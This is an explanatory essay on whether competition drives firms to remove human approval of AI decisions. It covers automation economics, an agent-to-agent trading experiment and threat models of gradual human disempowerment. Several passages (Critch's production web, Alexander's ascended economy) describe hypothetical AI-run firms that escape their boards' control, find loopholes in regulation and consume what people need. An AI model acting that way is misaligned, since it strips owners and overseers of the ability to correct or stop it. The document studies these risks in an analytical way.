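A manager who approves forty stock orders each Monday without reading them breaks no law, because no law requires her to approve them. If she approved forty dismissals in Dublin the same way, the firm would probably be in the same legal position as if the software had dismissed the workers by itself.

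## Would competition push every firm to do this, and what would follow?

The law leaves most decisions about stock, prices and advertising to the firm, so people may keep making them only where that pays. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies with strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage against companies that give AI systems more control, and may become uncompetitive. From there, four steps lead to people losing control of much of the economy:

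1. Removing people makes a firm faster or cheaper.
2. Its competitors have to follow or shrink.
3. The automated firms come to trade mainly with each other.
4. Owners, customers and governments lose the ability to steer them.

There is good evidence that some firms gain from removing people from some decisions. There is much less evidence that competitors must follow or that machines will do most of the trading, and hardly any that people would lose control.

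### The last day of a ten-day cycle

Suppose the marmalade maker revises its prices, orders and advertising every ten days. The staff spend nine days collecting figures and writing a plan, and the owner spends the tenth checking it. Skipping her check would shorten the cycle by only a tenth. If the firm then buys software that writes the plan in a few minutes, the cycle falls to about one day, nearly all of it spent on the check. Without the check, the firm could now revise its plan hundreds of times a day, so the owner has a much stronger reason to skip it.

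Economists call a step like this a bottleneck or *weak link*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that can only partly make up for one another. In a simple case of their model with two tasks, total output is:

output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task done. Working alone, the marmalade maker's staff could write a ninth of a plan a day, and the owner could check one plan a day. Together they finish 1 / (9 + 1), or a tenth of a plan a day. If software makes planning infinitely fast, the firm finishes one plan a day and can't go faster until somebody speeds up the check.

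Weak links could keep economic growth slow for a long time, even if AI improves quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues along historical lines. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. These figures are preliminary, and the economists used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in the past. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour with AI would raise GDP by 19%, assuming such labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead forecasts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's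 fastest scenario.

But slow growth across the economy doesn't protect the owner's check. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines, since better machines for the same tasks contributed little by themselves. A firm therefore has a reason to look for the next task as soon as it has automated one.

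Whether the owner's check should be that next task depends on what a day's delay costs. Suppose buyers' tastes shift once a month, and the firm loses £10 for each day its plan is out of date. The ten-day cycle costs the firm £100 a month and the one-day cycle costs it £10. Automating the planning saves £90 a month, but skipping the check saves at most another £10. If the check prevents more than £10 worth of mistakes a month, the owner should keep it, even though it now accounts for nearly all the delay.

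An advertising bid is worthless a second later, so a firm that took a day to check it would lose the sale. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for decisions that people mostly no longer make, such as bids, ride fares and courier dispatch, and much weaker for a monthly production plan.

### Why the last human task may be hard to automate

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) give another reason why people might stay. In *O-Ring Automation*, they study jobs in which the quality of one task multiplies the quality of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better.

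Suppose a buyer splits her day equally between ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. The quality of each task equals the share of the day she gives it, and her overall result is the product of the two qualities, ½ × ½, or 0.25. If the firm uses a program that orders with a quality of 0.4, slightly below her 0.5, she can negotiate all day, and the result rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4.

Now the firm considers a second program, which negotiates with a quality of 0.8. That is better than the 0.5 she achieved when she had two tasks, but worse than the 1 she achieves now. Replacing her would lower the result to 0.32. The firm might still do it to save her salary, but automating her first task has made her harder to replace at the second. Similarly, an owner who no longer has to supervise nine days of planning could check the finished plan much more carefully.

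In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans (2026) discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans thinks this can happen if the remaining work determines quality and lower costs bring in more customers. Otherwise, the firm may need fewer people. He expects AI to displace clerical workers more directly, as their work is closer to placing routine orders than to negotiating with suppliers.

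Automation could also raise pay at first and lower it later. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contrasts radiologists, whose pay has risen although AI can read scans, with Uber drivers, whose whole job a self-driving car can do. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, but automating the rest lowers them. A planner whose pay rises this year therefore can't assume that her job is safe.

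### A person in the middle

Whether a firm replaces a worker also depends on where her step falls in the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a firm may replace her even if she does the step more cheaply than the software would, because she interrupts a chain of automated steps.

Suppose a price change has three steps: forecasting sales, choosing the price and writing a notice to the shops. A person can choose the price in 6 minutes. A program gets each step right 90% of the time. Somebody needs 10 minutes to check its output, however many steps it has done. If the output is wrong, the program starts again.

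A person can choose the price in 6 minutes, while the program's choice needs about 11 minutes of checking on average. But if she works between two automated steps, somebody has to check each of those steps separately, which brings the total human work to about 28 minutes. If the program does all three steps and somebody checks only the notice at the end, the total is about 14 minutes, even allowing for more failures.

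This weakens the comparative advantage that Herbert Simon expected to preserve people's jobs. But the program has to be reliable. If it got each step right only 60% of the time, the full chain would take about 46 minutes of checking, compared with 39 if the person stayed in the middle.

To see whether firms use AI this way, Demirer and colleagues combined data on the order of steps in business processes with records of the tasks people use Claude for. The steps that AI did were next to each other far more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered through a process.

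These are the most relevant adoption data, and they fit the idea that automation spreads from one step to the next. They don't show how many firms have stopped requiring people to approve decisions, or whether competition pushed them to. The model also keeps a person at the end of every chain to check the chain's output, so it explains why a firm would remove the people in the middle better than why it would remove everyone.

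### Do competitors have to follow?

Suppose a competitor of the marmalade maker removes its staff from operational decisions and saves 5p a jar. If jars sell for £3.50 and cost £2 to make, the marmalade maker can match a 5p price cut and still earn £1.45 a jar. If competition has already pushed the price to £2.10, matching the cut would take half of its 10p profit. The pressure to follow is strongest where margins are thin and customers see little difference between products.

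Competition rewards profit, however, and removing people doesn't always raise it. At the spare-parts chain, merchants' changes to the forecasts raised profit, so a competitor that removed its merchants would have fallen behind. Andon Labs' shops were still losing money in September 2026, so nearby shopkeepers have little reason to copy them. Amazon took routine orders away from its buyers to meet its leaders' own targets, and that alone doesn't show that any competitor had to follow.

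Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, makes a case that depends less on the cost of each decision. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a person can. He thinks most people overlook the collective advantages of such companies:

- **Copying.** A company could copy its best engineer or its most successful team as often as it could afford the computing power. Copies of Google's chief executive could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers.
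- **Merging.** A central AI could absorb what every copy had learned, while today's chief executive sees only filtered reports.
- **Evolving.** A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because its staff and culture are hard to copy. An AI company could, so good ways of running a business would spread much faster.

If Patel is right, a shop with an excellent merged system could open a hundred more with the same management. Its competitors would be in trouble even if they made each decision just as quickly. Alibaba already does something similar with its ordering program. But copying the system helps a firm beat its competitors only if they can't buy the same software, so Patel expects firms to depend more on their own data and other intellectual property. He gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

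The history of the telephone suggests that even valuable automation can spread slowly. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start adopting it until the late 1910s and took decades more to finish. Call switching was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so the company couldn't replace the operators without changing much else.

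AT&T had little competition for most of that time, so a firm with strong competitors might have moved faster. Software is also easier to install than telephone exchanges. But the operators' work was tied to other functions, as pricing is tied to production and delivery. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* that relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which causes problems when parts of an organisation depend on each other. If the marmalade maker's price starts changing every day, a production manager with a monthly plan can't keep up. The firm can hold more stock to protect her plan, or automate production too. Automating one function can therefore create pressure to automate another, even without a competitor.

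Reducing competition might not stop automation either. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that hire from the same local workforce and share some of the same investors. When one of these companies hires more people, it pushes up wages at the others, which costs the shared investors money. Automating instead of hiring avoids this. The study tested the idea using mergers between investment institutions and found that shared ownership led to more automation.

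A law that applies to every competitor can remove the disadvantage of keeping people in decisions. If every delivery platform in a country must have a person make the decision to dismiss a courier, none of them loses business to a local competitor by complying. The law works less well when a competitor can operate from a country without the rule.

### Machines on both sides of a sale

The automated firms also need someone to trade with. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether AI agents could both buy and sell. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in a second-hand market. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Over the next week, their agents advertised, haggled and made 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

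Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and goods changed hands in only one. In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when half the items cost $12 or less. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

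The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results.

This is some evidence that competition could push firms towards better agents, since a firm with a worse one would pay more for its supplies. It also suggests that having a person approve each deal would do little to prevent bad prices. The price gap would probably be smaller for sugar, which has a published market price, than for a used bicycle. The traders were also volunteers who worked together at an AI company, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive.

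Shopping agents for the public still ask before they buy. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way for them to pay without seeing the user's card details. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. If a Dot finds marmalade on a website with automatic pricing, software handles both sides of the sale, but the buyer must still approve it.

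That may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) adds that Meta plans to fund its competing agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta would earn more if people let the agent buy more. But some retailers ban AI agents from their sites.

None of this shows that automated firms will trade mainly with each other, or that it would matter if they did. A sugar refiner already sells mostly to other companies, and this does no harm as long as people eventually eat the food made with the sugar. The more serious possibility is an economy whose final products no person wants.

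### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander imagined such an economy in his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time for good business reasons. Then an automated fund buys the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies, so the economy can grow enormously without serving anyone.

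Alexander describes one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell to people or to companies that do, so nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He also expects people to remain the final owners, because somebody had to invest in the first company.

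He does see two ways the accident could happen. First, algorithms could respond to each other in a loop. Two pricing algorithms once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to over $20 million this way, although that loop changed only a price and moved no goods. Second, small errors could compound. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each passes on 99% of what the next one wants, only about 37% of the customer's wishes reach the mine.

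Alexander worried most about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, and a very capable automated company would find more. He didn't expect an economy of such companies to develop, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world first.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story in which competition is the main reason companies automate their management. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and it improves until it can do most of the managers' work. Companies that don't rely heavily on it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade among themselves and form a "production web" that needs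 nothing from any company outside it.

Goods become very cheap, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Company boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts find it hard to identify any harm while prices are so low. By the time people understand that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy what people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

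Fixing a single company may change little if competition keeps pushing all the others the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person usually catches up. His story ends the same way whether managers or engineers are replaced first. In a third version, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

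### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues agree that competition would drive the change, but they focus more on wages. People influence the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because companies need workers and customers. In the US, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people earn less and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

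Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people are still well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct £70 of spending in an economy of £100. If the economy grows to £1,000 and they direct £100 of it, they are richer than before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 10%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs. That could happen if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, and the price of food rose tenfold while they still had only £100 to spend.

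Governments could share the gains through taxes and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. They know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and similar ones for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If bottlenecks delay that progress, governments would have more time to respond.

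### Could a fully automated firm still serve its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, a critic accepts that a firm could automate completely, trade with other automated firms and compete as hard as possible, but asks why it would stop serving its shareholders. If every AI system in the firm aims to benefit the shareholders, anyone who expects this has to explain at what point the firm starts spending money against their interests. The critic adds that people already trade and compete through companies, and that most of what companies produce eventually becomes something people want. An AI chief executive that saw a disaster coming could also tell the board.

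In Critch's account, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. Then they decide that the meetings slow the company down, and tell the AI to act without asking them. It may even warn them that it will then follow their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none wants to be the only one that does.

In a simple example, two firms each earn £100 a week. Meetings with the AI are worth another £20 a week to each board, because the firm then does more of what the directors want. A firm that drops the meetings takes £30 a week from a competitor that keeps them.

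| One board's choice | Result if the other keeps meetings | Result if the other drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep meetings | £120 | £90 |
| Drop meetings | £130 | £100 |

Each board gains £10 by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with £100 each instead of £120. But if dropping the meetings took only £10 from the competitor, each board would do better to keep them.

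Much of the disagreement depends on that figure. The critic thinks looking after human interests costs a firm very little. Critch agrees the cost is tiny in the long run, but thinks firms that ignore those interests could gain a decisive lead early on. The ten-day cycle suggests the cost varies a great deal between industries. Waiting for a weekly meeting would cost a marmalade maker almost nothing, but a trading firm could lose all its business.

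The boards could also agree to keep their meetings, but Critch points out that competition law may be an obstacle. They also couldn't easily rely on the threats of retaliation that help two shops keep their prices high, because a competitor's board meetings are harder to observe than its prices. A law requiring the meetings could work, as long as firms couldn't avoid it by moving to another country.

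Another reader of Critch's post challenged the idea that a firm serves its shareholders if it raises its share price. A shareholder may live downstream of the firm's factory, buy its overpriced products or own shares in a competitor that the firm destroys. She can lose more in these ways than she gains from the higher share price. A merged system that maximised the share price exactly as instructed could therefore harm the firm's owners.

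### A milder history

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches the long-term effects of AI, gives a less alarming account in *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history that he says is not a prediction. Firms first automate tasks, then the choice of which tasks to automate, and then most management. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 but are mostly gimmicks. Later in the 2030s, many firms slow to adopt the technology go out of business because they can't compete on price. Cotton-Barratt agrees with Critch about this effect of competition.

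He differs on what happens next. In his history, nearly every country still requires human directors, and regulators break up the largest companies. Automated firms cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced. But some firms automate illegal behaviour with the help of small software suppliers that go bankrupt when caught. Regulators adopt new technology more slowly than the firms they regulate, and many directors let AI do most of their work. The history shows that firms could automate heavily without a catastrophe, but not that people would stay firmly in control.

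### Staff and owners

| View | Operational staff | Owners' control |
|---|---|---|
| Jones; Gans and Goldfarb | Less routine work, with higher pay possible for those at the remaining bottlenecks | The models don't address it |
| Patel | AI replaces all workers and managers | Weaker, because AI managers know far more than shareholders |
| Alexander | Robots and algorithms replace them | People probably remain the final owners, but regulation gets much harder |
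| Critch | They leave with generous packages | Boards give up their check-ins, then can't stop the firms |
| Critch's critic | Automation can still replace them | A firm can still serve its shareholders |
| Kulveit and colleagues | They lose wages and bargaining power | People may stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy |
| Cotton-Barratt | Most managers go first, and many manual workers later | Human boards remain, but many lean heavily on AI |

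Most of these writers expect operational staff to lose much of their work, and disagree mainly about how the owners would fare. Even if the critic is right, the benefits would go to people who own shares. A stock planner who lost her job and owned no shares would depend on new work, lower prices or government support.

The evidence that staff lose control is also stronger than the evidence that owners do. Amazon's buyers did lose routine decisions, but no firm is known to have lost control to its merged system. If a board tried to change its system's objective and found that it couldn't without ruining the company, that would be the first real evidence of the loss of control that Critch describes.
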